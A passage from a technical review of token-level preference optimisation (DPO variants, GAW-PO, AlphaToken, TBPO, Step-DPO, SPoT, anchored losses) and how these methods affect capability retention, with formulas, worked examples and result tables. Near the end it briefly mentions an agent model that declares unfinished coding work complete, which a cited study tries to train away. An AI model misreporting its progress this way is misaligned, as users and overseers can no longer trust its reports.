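| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.05 | 12.88 | 6.56 |
| DPO | 23.29 | 9.76 | 3.45 |
| RePAIR | 23.72 | 8.28 | 3.01 |

RePAIR reduced repetition more than DPO did, but DPO achieved 68 per cent of RePAIR's improvement on three-token sequences and 88 per cent on six-token ones, and it raised perplexity less.

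The comparison does not isolate the effect of token-level training, because RePAIR and DPO both train on every token from the start of the loop to the end of each continuation. DPO's terms for the identical text before the loop cancel. RePAIR's loss averages over tokens, whereas DPO's sums over them, and RePAIR also has a switch-off and no reference model. Lee and colleagues' formula for DPO takes its reference probabilities from a teacher model, apparently the original unpruned one, instead of the usual reference model.

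RePAIR did not harm general abilities in Lee and colleagues' tests. When they added it to distillation, which trains the pruned model to imitate the original, the average score on six common-sense and question-answering tests rose from 60.4 to 61.4, and the share of repetitive outputs fell from 7.3 to 2.2 per cent. Unlikelihood training reduced that share only to 5.4 per cent and slightly increased repetition in a larger Llama model. But they report no general test scores for DPO, so their results do not show whether RePAIR protects abilities that DPO would damage.

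The same pairs would allow a direct test of granularity. One run would train on the full continuations and another on only the first token of each, with the same loss. The runs would differ only in how much of the text carries the training signal. Lee and colleagues do not report such a test.

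## Weighting and masking tokens in whole-response pairs

Most preference datasets contain pairs of whole responses, with no labels showing which token made a response worse. A developer can still concentrate the update on particular tokens by giving each token its own weight in the DPO loss. This requires no new data, but the developer must estimate which tokens matter.

### The weighted margin

Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the token at position $t$, relative to the reference model.

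DPO's margin is the sum of these changes over the chosen response minus their sum over the rejected one. The weighted margin multiplies each change by a weight $a_t$:

$$m_a = \left(a^w_1\delta^w_1 + \dots + a^w_{T_w}\delta^w_{T_w}\right) - \left(a^l_1\delta^l_1 + \dots + a^l_{T_l}\delta^l_{T_l}\right)$$

The loss is still $-\log \sigma(\beta m_a)$, which is ordinary DPO when every weight is 1. If the weights are all 0 or 1, they form a mask. A masked token stays in the model's context, and its probability can still change because the model uses the same parameters to predict every token.

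With the weights held fixed, a chosen token's coefficient in the update is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_a)\,a_t$. The weights therefore divide the update among a pair's tokens and also change the multiplier $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_a)$, which scales the pair's whole update. Suppose beta is 0.1 and DPO's margin is 30, of which 20 comes from tokens that a mask would remove. DPO's multiplier is then 0.0047, while the masked loss has a margin of 10 and a multiplier of 0.027. The remaining tokens' coefficients are nearly six times as large as under DPO, so comparing the two methods at the same beta does not isolate the effect of token choice.

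Weighting the tokens also removes DPO's theoretical justification. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that a weighted sum of token terms is no longer the log-ratio of two probability distributions over responses. Unlike DPO's loss, the weighted loss therefore does not follow from maximising a reward under a KL penalty.

### Where the weights come from

The main difference between these methods is the source of their weights.

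- A second trained model: TIS-DPO compares each token's probability under two contrasting models, such as one trained with DPO and one trained with the preferences reversed. SePO, the selective method described earlier, scores tokens with a separate DPO model and trains on the highest-scoring ones, often the top 30 per cent.
- The model's own confidence: ConfPO selects tokens using the probabilities that the model in training gives them, so it needs no second model.
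- A learned mask: SparsePO learns the weights during training, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero.
- Matching between responses: OTPO and AAO compare the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. AAO gives a lower weight to tokens that have a close match on the other side.
- Token frequency: ADPO, which Saini and colleagues built on their audit of frequent tokens, masks about 50 of the most common vocabulary entries.
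- Gradients: TI-DPO measures how strongly the model's output depends on each token. GAW-PO estimates whether penalising a token would work against the chosen response.

Methods that ignore context can misjudge a token. AAO compares tokens by their input embeddings, which are the same wherever the token appears. In an example from Dutulescu and colleagues, a wrong "2" in the rejected calculation counts as shared content because the chosen response also contains a 2. ADPO has a similar weakness. When Saini and colleagues applied their frequency rule to UltraFeedback responses, the list for Qwen2.5 included every digit from 0 to 5. If one answer ended in 102 and the other in 103, a mask based on that list would remove the only digit that differs between them.

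TAB-PO, which Fodeh and colleagues designed for structured records, puts its token weights in an added likelihood term. This term raises the probability of low-confidence tokens in the chosen record. It resembles DPO-Positive but applies to individual tokens, so it can protect a rare label even when the rest of the record is already probable.

### Modelling a preference at every token

TDPO and TBPO are also token-level methods, but neither is mainly a way to weight tokens. TDPO rewrites DPO's preference model in terms of token-level advantages and gives every token's log-ratio the same weight. It also adds a KL term at each position, computed over the model's whole next-token distribution rather than only the token in the response.

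Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that TDPO and TIS-DPO still assume a single preference between whole responses and only redistribute it. Their method, TBPO, assumes a separate preference at each step. It compares the token at position $t$ of the chosen response with the token at position $t$ of the rejected one. With the logistic version of the loss, and up to a constant factor, the loss for a pair is the average over positions of

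$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\delta^w_t - \delta^l_t - c_t\right)\right)$$

TBPO needs the correction $c_t$ because the two tokens follow different text. If the chosen response is already in a better position before token $t$, the correction reduces the update so the token does not get credit for the earlier text. One version of TBPO trains a small network to estimate this correction, and the other calculates it from KL divergences.

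DPO has one multiplier for the whole pair, whereas TBPO has one for each position, so a position that the model already separates well stops contributing while others continue to train. But pairing tokens by position can be arbitrary when the responses differ in wording. In the earlier example of a sum with a reworded answer, the wrong 8 in the rejected response is paired with the 0 in 107 in the chosen response because both are the fifteenth token. TBPO also stops at the length of the shorter response, so it ignores the end of the longer one.

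Nguyen and colleagues tested general capabilities on six benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, the factual test TruthfulQA and the common-sense test WinoGrande. The table gives the averages.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO, learned correction | 60.95 | 70.38 |
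| TBPO, KL correction | 60.73 | 70.50 |

Every method improved on the starting model, so TBPO's advantage here is a larger gain rather than a smaller loss. TDPO did worse than DPO on Mistral but better on Llama. The reported error margins cover uncertainty from the test questions but not variation between training runs.

### How GAW-PO calculates its weights

GAW-PO leaves the chosen response unchanged and reduces the penalty on rejected tokens that have something in common with it. It calculates all the weights in five steps before training.

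1. Attach a low-rank adapter to the frozen starting model. The adapter's roughly 160 million parameters provide a manageable space in which to compare gradients. Training never updates the adapter.
2. For each chosen response, add up the gradients of its tokens. GAW-PO divides each gradient by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, because confident tokens would otherwise contribute almost nothing.
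3. Average these directions over all the pairs in the dataset, about 209,000 in the experiment.
4. For each rejected token, take the inner product of its gradient with the direction for its own pair and with the average direction. The larger of the two is the token's score $s_t$.
5. Divide the scores in each response by the largest absolute score and convert them into weights with $a_t = \sigma(-s_t / \max|s|)$.

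A high score means lowering the token's probability would also move the model away from the chosen response, so the token gets a small weight. DPO then trains the whole model with the token weights fixed.

The method targets the gradient overlap that causes likelihood displacement. The overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is a sum with one term for each rejected token. In the earlier numerical example it was 5, more than the 4 of $\|g_w\|^2$, so the chosen response lost probability. Suppose three rejected tokens contribute 4, 2 and −1 to that total. Leaving out the average direction and the rescaling in step 2, GAW-PO gives:

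| Rejected token | Contribution to overlap | Weight | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| Second | 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Third | −1 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Total | 5 | | 1.27 |

The overlap is now well below 4, so the chosen response gains probability. Multiplying all three contributions by 0.489, the average weight in the experiment, would reduce the total to 2.4, which is also low enough for the chosen response to gain. Penalising the rejected response less, as DPO-Shift does, can therefore produce part of the same benefit without identifying particular tokens.

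GAW-PO's formula also restricts its weights to between 0.27 and 0.73, so every rejected token is penalised, but less than under DPO. The most heavily penalised token has at most 2.7 times the weight of the least penalised one. GAW-PO therefore updates on the whole response with uneven weights, rather than on only a few positions.

In Dutulescu and colleagues' examples, the weights depend on context. One prompt requires a JSON array and nothing else, but the rejected response wraps the array in a code block. The block's opening marker, which breaks the instruction, gets a large weight, and the closing marker gets a smaller one. In a chemistry answer, the word "acid" gets a high weight where it is wrong and a low weight where it is right.

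### GAW-PO against DPO

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, averaging three runs. With beta at 0.1, GAW-PO scored 41.99 on average, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 39.86 for the starting model. Of the three competing token-weighting methods, TIS-DPO scored 41.34, while TI-DPO (40.91) and AAO (40.52) did slightly worse than DPO.

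DPO raised the score on all 11 tests, so there was no measured capability loss for GAW-PO to prevent. GAW-PO scored higher than DPO on eight tests, but its GPQA score was 29.76, below both DPO's 33.26 and the starting model's 31.47.

The DPO baseline was not well matched to GAW-PO. GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, five times the rate used for DPO, and both had a beta of 0.1. In a separate experiment with the higher learning rate for both methods, DPO did best at a beta of about 0.02. The 0.97-point gap could therefore come partly from GAW-PO's more aggressive training.

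That second experiment varied beta from 0.2 down to 0.002. The two methods behaved similarly at the higher values. Below 0.02, DPO deteriorated quickly, and at 0.002 it lost almost all its performance. GAW-PO reached its best average at 0.002, 47.82, which was higher than DPO's at any beta tested.

DPO's multiplier falls to half its initial value at a margin of about 550 when beta is 0.002, compared with 11 when beta is 0.1, so DPO keeps increasing the margin for far longer at the lower beta. The sweep kept the learning rate at $10^{-5}$, so it does not show whether DPO would also have collapsed at the lower rate used in the main comparison.

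Two control runs at a beta of 0.002 help separate the effect of choosing tokens from the effect of a smaller penalty. One gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489. The other drew each token's weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Test | Starting model | GAW-PO | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.70 | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 44.40 | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
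| MMLU | 66.75 | 69.98 | 68.03 | 67.86 |
| HumanEval+ (Python functions) | 68.84 | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 56.38 | 59.11 | 55.85 | 54.20 |
| Average of all 11 | 39.86 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Equal weights prevented DPO's collapse and gave about three quarters of GAW-PO's gain over the starting model. Most of the benefit at this setting therefore came from a smaller penalty on the rejected response, combined with a low beta. On the MATH benchmark, all three sets of weights gave almost the same score.

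Coding is the exception, and the coding results bear most directly on capability loss. On HumanEval+, the model lost 6 points with equal weights and 15 with random ones, but gained more than 6 with GAW-PO. Because the data, loss and average penalty were the same or nearly so, this is some of the better evidence that choosing tokens can protect an ability. HumanEval+ and the two other coding tests account for 79 per cent of GAW-PO's advantage over equal weights.

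However, the coding result may be fragile. In another version of GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the average direction in step 3 with several directions, each an average over a cluster of similar pairs. With four or eight clusters, the HumanEval+ score stayed near 75.6, but with two it fell to 63.0, about the same as with equal weights. Such a large drop from a small change in the weights suggests that the model may switch between two ways of answering, perhaps in the format of its code. The random control is also imperfect, because its weights vary more widely than GAW-PO's. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights among the tokens of each response would give a better-matched control.

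Calculating the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run. A developer can reuse the weights for further runs on the same dataset and starting model, but a single run, including the weight calculation, takes more than two and a half times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

### Scoring adaptation and retention separately

GAW-PO protects behaviour that appears in the chosen responses, which may not include the abilities most at risk. Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, try to protect abilities outside the training data as well. Their method gives each token a value with two parts:

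$$\Phi_t = \nabla \ell_t \cdot \nabla J_{\text{target}} + \lambda\, \nabla \ell_t \cdot \nabla J_{\text{keep}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the token's contribution to the training loss. $J_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on 32 held-out examples of the new task, and $J_{\text{keep}}$ stands for damage to existing abilities. If an inner product is positive, a small training step on that token also lowers the corresponding loss. The setting $\lambda$, 1.5 by default, controls how much retention counts.

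Developers rarely have data that represent every ability they want to keep, so AlphaToken estimates the damage from changes in the parameters:

$$J_{\text{keep}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F_1(\theta_1 - \theta_1^{\text{ref}})^2 + F_2(\theta_2 - \theta_2^{\text{ref}})^2 + \dots\right]$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ is large when a small change in parameter $i$ would noticeably alter the reference model's output. A token scores higher if training on it would move sensitive parameters back towards their original values. At the start of training, no parameters have moved, so this part of the score is zero and AlphaToken selects tokens for adaptation alone.

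AlphaToken bases its estimate on Fisher information calculated from 1,000 prompts in the new training set, so a parameter that matters for mathematics but has little effect on those prompts would get little protection. In supervised fine-tuning, however, Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the estimated scores and scores from 32 real benchmark questions.

A token provides context for the tokens after it, so each part of the value AlphaToken gives it also includes its estimated effect on up to 32 later predictions. AlphaToken then keeps the highest-valued half of the tokens in each batch, separately for chosen and rejected responses. DPO's multiplier still comes from the full margin. When Liu and colleagues calculated it from the masked margin instead, the model did worse on both general capability and preference tests.

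Liu and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared AlphaToken with DPO and three token-level alternatives. In each cell below, the first number is the average score on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU and GSM8K. The second is the average win rate on two chat tests judged by a model.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.91 / 3.10 | 45.14 / 8.59 | 62.51 / 14.12 |
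| DPO | 40.18 / 11.13 | 43.55 / 20.94 | 60.80 / 32.11 |
| ConfPO | 40.46 / 15.07 | 44.30 / 26.68 | 61.49 / 33.82 |
| SePO | 38.59 / 15.93 | 42.69 / 26.62 | 60.21 / 34.03 |
| TI-DPO | 40.93 / 13.90 | 44.28 / 24.99 | 61.61 / 32.33 |
| AlphaToken | 41.37 / 17.62 | 44.42 / 29.63 | 62.29 / 36.68 |

DPO lost 1.6 to 1.7 points of general capability, and AlphaToken lost 0.2 to 0.7. SePO lost more than DPO in all three models, although it trained on only selected tokens. AlphaToken beat the next-best method on general capability by 0.44 points for Llama, 0.12 for Gemma and 0.68 for Qwen. Only the Qwen margin is larger than the reported standard deviations, which are about half a point.

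An ablation on Gemma shows more clearly why AlphaToken retains more. All three masked runs below keep half the tokens and differ only in how the tokens are chosen.

| Tokens trained | General capability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.14 | 8.59 |
| All (DPO) | 43.55 | 20.94 |
| Half, chosen for adaptation | 42.73 | 31.06 |
| Half, chosen for retention | 45.08 | 23.40 |
| Half, chosen for both | 44.42 | 29.63 |

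Training only on tokens chosen for adaptation caused a larger capability loss than training on every token. When the tokens were chosen only for retention, the loss almost disappeared, and the model still had a higher win rate than with DPO. Protecting the model therefore depended on selecting tokens for retention, and training on fewer tokens was not enough. Liu and colleagues do not report results for a random mask in preference training, so the experiment does not show how well the model would retain its capabilities if half the tokens were chosen without scoring.

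The drop in DPO's average score in this comparison is not typical either. Nguyen and colleagues also used versions of UltraFeedback, and their results imply that DPO raised the average on the same four tests by 5.7 points for Mistral and 3.1 for Llama-3-8B. The starting models and training recipes differed, and either difference could explain the opposite result.

Liu and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 for DPO and do not report tuning it. When they raised AlphaToken's beta from 0.05 to 0.3, its win rate rose from 27.8 to 30.3 and its general capability fell from 44.6 to 43.4. This fits Pollanen's description of a high beta as stronger pressure. The GAW-PO sweep showed the reverse, with lower values being more aggressive. DPO could therefore be at a disadvantage because its untuned beta is either too high or too low.

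AlphaToken took 7.7 hours for an epoch of preference training on Llama, compared with 5.6 for ConfPO and 6.4 for TI-DPO.

### Masking tokens in supervised fine-tuning

The same selection works without preference pairs. In supervised fine-tuning, a mask sets the coefficients of some tokens to zero. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models on Magicoder, a set of 75,000 coding problems with solutions. For Gemma-3-4B, they report:

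| Training | General capability | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.23 | 37.00 | 35.36 |
| All tokens | 45.20 | 24.12 | 58.79 |
| All tokens, LoRA | 48.29 | 31.44 | 54.62 |
| STM mask | 50.00 | 36.21 | 54.01 |
| AlphaToken mask | 50.26 | 36.58 | 62.15 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered general capability by 6 points and the model's GSM8K score by a third. Masking tokens with either STM or AlphaToken prevented most of this loss. STM, which selects tokens by how well the model already predicts them, reduced the coding gain, whereas AlphaToken increased it.

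This experiment did include a random mask, which scored 48.8 overall (the mean of general capability and HumanEval), 7.4 points below AlphaToken. Training on every token scored 52.0, so discarding half the tokens at random did not help. The 3.2-point gap is surprisingly large, because a random half of the tokens should on average move the model in the same direction as all of them. On mathematics data, AlphaToken again retained more general capability than ordinary fine-tuning (49.5 against 44.2), but it learned slightly less of the target task.

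STM's result suggests that poorly predicted tokens may cause much of the forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) focuses on those where the model confidently predicts something other than the training text. A training token with a probability of 0.01 fits this description if the model gives another token a probability of 0.97, but not if it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens.

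The target token's logit has the same gradient, 0.99, in both cases. In the first, the update also pushes down the model's preferred token with a gradient of 0.97, which overwrites a specific prediction. In the second, it pushes down each alternative with a gradient of only 0.01. A probability threshold would treat the two target tokens alike, but the entropy of the model's prediction is about 0.17 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Weighting by entropy can therefore reduce the update where the target contradicts a confident prediction and keep it where the model is unsure.

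Such conflicts are not always harmful. If the model is confidently wrong, the training may be meant to overwrite its prediction, and entropy alone is not enough to tell whether the model or the training text is right.

### Win rates, controls and seeds

There is little evidence on whether many of these methods preserve a model's existing capabilities. Dutulescu and colleagues note that most earlier token-level methods were tested either on dialogue, safety or summarisation with model judges, or on a single domain. The SePO results show that a model can win more comparisons scored by model judges while getting worse at arithmetic.

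Saini and colleagues evaluated ADPO, a recent example, with a reward model and three judge-scored chat tests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.43 to 53.06 per cent. They tried three values of beta for DPO, which makes their baseline stronger than those in the GAW-PO and AlphaToken comparisons. Against this baseline, SePO gained only 0.3 points and SparsePO 1.0, while TDPO lost 0.4.

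ADPO's gain depends heavily on how many vocabulary entries it masks. Masking about 50 helped, but masking about 25 lowered the win rate to 48.15 per cent and masking about 100 lowered it to 42.70, both below DPO. The result for 25 is hard to explain if common tokens simply dilute the signal, because masking fewer of them should still help a little.

Masking 50 random vocabulary entries gave 50.18 per cent, close to DPO, but this control removes very little text because most entries are rare. In a separate count with the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, Saini and colleagues needed about 21,000 random entries on average to cover as much text as the 52 most frequent ones. They did not train a model with a random mask of that size, so the gain could come from removing a large share of the tokens rather than the common ones.

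The evidence from repeated runs is also weak. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 versions of DPO using the same code, data and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with five random seeds each. After correcting for 19 comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K, and only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points lower.

The 20 methods change features such as the shape of the loss, the reference model or the adjustment for length, and none was designed to weight or mask individual tokens. The study is therefore a reason to be sceptical of new DPO losses in general, but it does not test the methods described here.

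Its failure to find improvements is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The best variant, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points, but the p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Li says that five seeds were enough to detect a one-point difference, but if the test could not confirm a gain of four points, it had little chance of confirming a gain of one. Twelve of the variants also had identical final losses across all five seeds, so those runs may not have been independent repeats.

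DPO's GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs. With that much variation, a one-point gain on a single test would be hard to establish from three runs, the number that Dutulescu et al. and Liu et al. used. Their averages over several tests should vary less, so the gains on individual tests need more caution.

Li also tested six of the trained models, including the DPO one, on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Every method had trained on whole responses, but all the averages stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's 59.30, so there was almost no loss for token weighting to prevent on the abilities Li measured. However, the training was short and used pairs built from the model's own answers to mathematics problems, and the tests did not cover coding or instruction-following.

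## Building training data so that the update falls on a few tokens

Weighting tokens requires an estimate of which ones matter. A developer can instead keep the ordinary loss and build pairs whose responses differ mainly at the mistake. DPO's terms for the identical opening cancel, so most of the signal falls where the two responses diverge. However, training on such similar responses can also cause likelihood displacement.

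### Branching at the first wrong step

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to mathematics. They had a model write numbered steps, kept the solutions with wrong answers, and used GPT-4 or a person to find the first wrong step. The model then wrote several continuations from the last correct step. If a continuation reached the right answer, its first step became the chosen response and the original wrong step became the rejected one. The correct steps before the mistake are part of the prompt, and the loss does not include the text after the mistake.

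In one problem, the model must find the smallest positive integer $x$ such that $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. After three correct steps, it has to add multiples of 12 to −2505. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30, whereas adding 12 × 209 would have given the answer, 3. The chosen step reaches 3 by division. Because the two steps use different methods, training also penalises the valid method of adding multiples of 12. Step-DPO narrows the update to a single step, but that step can still contain many harmless tokens.

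With 5,000 training pairs, whole-response DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 54.8 to 55.0, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8. For a 72-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the score from 61.7 to 62.5, and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the larger model gives the stronger evidence. The source of the chosen step also mattered, since the smaller model reached only 55.1 when GPT-4 wrote the corrections. Lai and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show the effect on other abilities.

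Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Step-DPO* that Step-DPO optimises only one step and depends on people or GPT-4 to find the error. Their method trains a model to score each step and uses those scores across the whole solution, so the update is less localised.

### Editing the model's own answer

A stronger model can also correct a whole answer while keeping most of its text. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to fix the faulty parts of each rejected response, using the original chosen response as a guide. The corrected text became the new chosen response. Compared with the original pairs, training on the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss raised the average score on four question-answering tests from 61.3 to 63.4 per cent and the mathematics average from 48.3 to 49.1. In chat, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B rose from 16.0 to 20.6 per cent, but its raw win rate fell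 slightly.

GPT-4's edits may have been better answers than the originals. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) controlled for this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo either revised each answer or wrote a new one. They tested the trained models on MixEval-Hard, which draws difficult questions from MMLU, GSM8K and other general benchmarks. DPO lowered the average score over 18 checkpoints by 1.7 points with revised answers and by 6.9 with new ones. On a second version of the test, the score rose by 2.8 points with revised answers and fell by 4.4 with new ones.

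The original and revised answers still differed by 1,108 characters on average. Their token overlap was 43 per cent, only slightly above the 39 per cent for two answers that Llama wrote independently. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three but also added a remark about the city's culinary status. The advantage of revisions over new answers may therefore come from differences that are more relevant, not just fewer.

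Greater similarity within pairs did not always help. Jiang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into six equal groups by edit distance and trained a model on each. With ordinary DPO, the most similar pairs gave the lowest chat win rate, 7.7 per cent, and the third group gave the highest, 10.5 per cent. This could be because of displacement, or because near-identical answers do not really differ in quality.

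### Surgical Post-Training

*Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) combines edited answers with a different loss. Its method, SPoT, starts with a model's wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrects each answer, with instructions to keep the valid parts and match the model's style. Lin and Han discard any correction that still reaches a wrong answer. In one example, the original answer gives 100 as the number of rectangles in a four-by-four array of dots because it uses five lines in each direction instead of four. The corrected answer is 36.

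A filter then removes heavily rewritten answers. If $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both answers in the same order, allowing gaps, the change ratio is

$$R = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{length of the corrected answer}}$$

Lin and Han remove pairs in which more than 60% of the correction's tokens fall outside the shared sequence. A 500-token correction can therefore contain 300 such tokens, so the edits may not be very localised. An early mistake often requires changes to everything that follows.

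They compared several losses on the same 4,000 pairs, using Qwen3-8B. SFT+ is supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers. Reward-SFT also uses only those answers, but its loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w)$, where $r_w = \beta\Delta(y_w)$ is DPO's implicit reward for the chosen response. SPoT-BCE adds a separate term for the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(r_w) - \log \sigma(-r_l)$$

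SPoT-BCO, the main version, subtracts a running average of the rewards from both $r_w$ and $r_l$. In the table below, the mathematics score is the average of six tests, and in Connect4 the model has to find winning moves in the board game.

| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | Connect4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT+ | 50.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
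| DPO | 46.9 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| SPoT-BCE | 51.5 | 49.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| SPoT-BCO | 52.1 | 46.8 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

SFT+ improved the model's mathematics but weakened its instruction-following, so training on corrected answers close to the model's own text was not enough to prevent a decline. Lin and Han attribute Reward-SFT's better retention to its falling multiplier. With beta at 0.1, the multiplier starts at 0.05 and drops to 0.012 once the answer's log-probability has risen by 20, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it stays at 1. But Lin and Han trained SFT+ at five times SPoT's learning rate, so larger updates could explain some of SFT+'s decline.

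Reward-SFT lowered the mathematics score. Lin and Han found that making the corrected answer more likely also made the wrong one more likely, because the two shared so much text. DPO made the wrong answer less likely, but the chosen answer's reward stopped growing steadily later in training. DPO preserved general abilities but barely changed the mathematics average, so Lin and Han replaced its loss. They conclude that DPO is inadequate for reasoning, although the Connect4 score nearly tripled under DPO. Such a large gain from mathematics data may partly reflect better-formatted answers.

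SPoT's separate terms improved mathematics scores by about 5 points. BCO gained slightly more than BCE but lost 2.1 points on GPQA, while BCE showed no loss on the general tests in the table. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SPoT-BCO raised the mathematics score from 18.6 to 20.7 and lowered IFEval by 0.4 points, while SFT+ lowered it by 5.0. The reported error margins cover repeated sampling from a trained model, not repeated training runs.

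Both the data and the loss affected the results. With 2,000 pairs and the BCO loss, corrected answers gave a mathematics average of 49.0, compared with 44.1 for answers that Gemini wrote from scratch. But corrections are also closer to the model's own writing, so some or all of this gain may come from nearly on-policy data rather than from localisation. Making the filter stricter, by lowering its limit from 0.6 to 0.5 at the same data size, gave no clear further benefit. The average on three small mathematics competitions fell from 37.4 to 35.1, and IFEval rose by 0.4 points.

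GRPO reached higher competition scores than SPoT, including 36.3 compared with 28.0 on AIME 2024, but it lowered IFEval by 1.8 points and Connect4 by 3.2. It also took about 104 GPU-hours, while SPoT took 8. Starting GRPO from the SPoT model raised the AIME score to 41.3 and left IFEval 0.9 points below its original score.

### Clear credit and likelihood displacement

The similarity of hidden vectors predicts displacement better than edit distance does. Shared words after the first difference can lose probability, so the length of a shared ending matters too.

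Suppose an update adds 2 to the log-probability of the corrected token and subtracts 0.05 from that of each later token that the two responses share. The chosen response's log-probability rises by 1 if 20 tokens follow the correction, but falls by 3 if 100 do. The gain on the corrected token is therefore more likely to outweigh the later losses when the pair ends soon after the difference, as in Step-DPO. Displacement, a fall in the chosen response's probability, is more likely when a long shared ending follows or when the competing tokens have very similar internal representations.

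Anchoring adds a condition on the chosen response itself. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed two anchored losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more, which is useful when the chosen response is better than the rejected one but worse than what the model already writes. The table gives the average change on the first version of MixEval-Hard.

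| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the model's answer | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new answer | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |
| Judge chooses between the model's own answers | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Judge chooses between other models' answers | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |

DPO lowered performance on average when trained on revised answers, whereas anchoring the objective to raise the chosen answer's probability improved it. Lowering that probability worked better when the answers came from other models, where about 80 per cent of the chosen answers were from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A fall in the chosen answer's probability can therefore be desirable.

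Anchoring keeps the chosen answer probable, but this helps only if the answers in a pair differ in ways that matter to quality. The probabilities of revised and newly written answers changed similarly during training, but only the revised answers improved the model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues infer that many differences in the new answers were irrelevant to quality.

An upward anchor also weakens the localisation, because the update spreads beyond the correction to the opening that both responses share. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has changed the log-probabilities by +10 for the chosen response and −30 for the rejected one. DPO multiplies both responses' gradients by 0.0018, so the gradients on the shared opening still cancel. SPoT-BCE multiplies them by 0.027 for the chosen response and 0.005 for the rejected one, which leaves a net upward push of 0.022 on every token in the opening.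 This may do little harm, since the opening is usually valid text that the model wrote itself.

BCO's anchor is looser because it follows the average reward. If every chosen and rejected reward fell by the same amount, the average would fall too, and the loss would eventually return to its previous value. In Lin and Han's runs, BCO nevertheless raised the chosen answers more than BCE did.

### Training on an agent's actions

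Agents produce long transcripts in which most tokens are not decisions, and preference pairs can target a faulty step in these too. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which tests whether changing a step would have prevented a failure and then pairs the wrong step with a corrected one.

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) use successful transcripts instead of pairs. They wanted to stop a capable 120-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, from repeating failed steps or declaring unfinished work complete. A stronger model supplied 1,590 coding transcripts. The transcript format marks where reasoning ends and a tool call begins, so the researchers could select spans without estimating the importance of each token.

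Context, such as tool output and earlier turns, makes up 83 per cent of the training tokens and has no loss. Another 11 per cent is reasoning. The supervised loss covers the remaining tokens, fewer than 6 per cent, which consist of the end of the reasoning, the tool call and the end of the turn. A penalty holds the reasoning near the original model. For each transcript, $R$ is the average log-probability of its reasoning tokens under the original model minus that under the trained model, and the penalty is

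$$k(R) = e^R - R - 1$$

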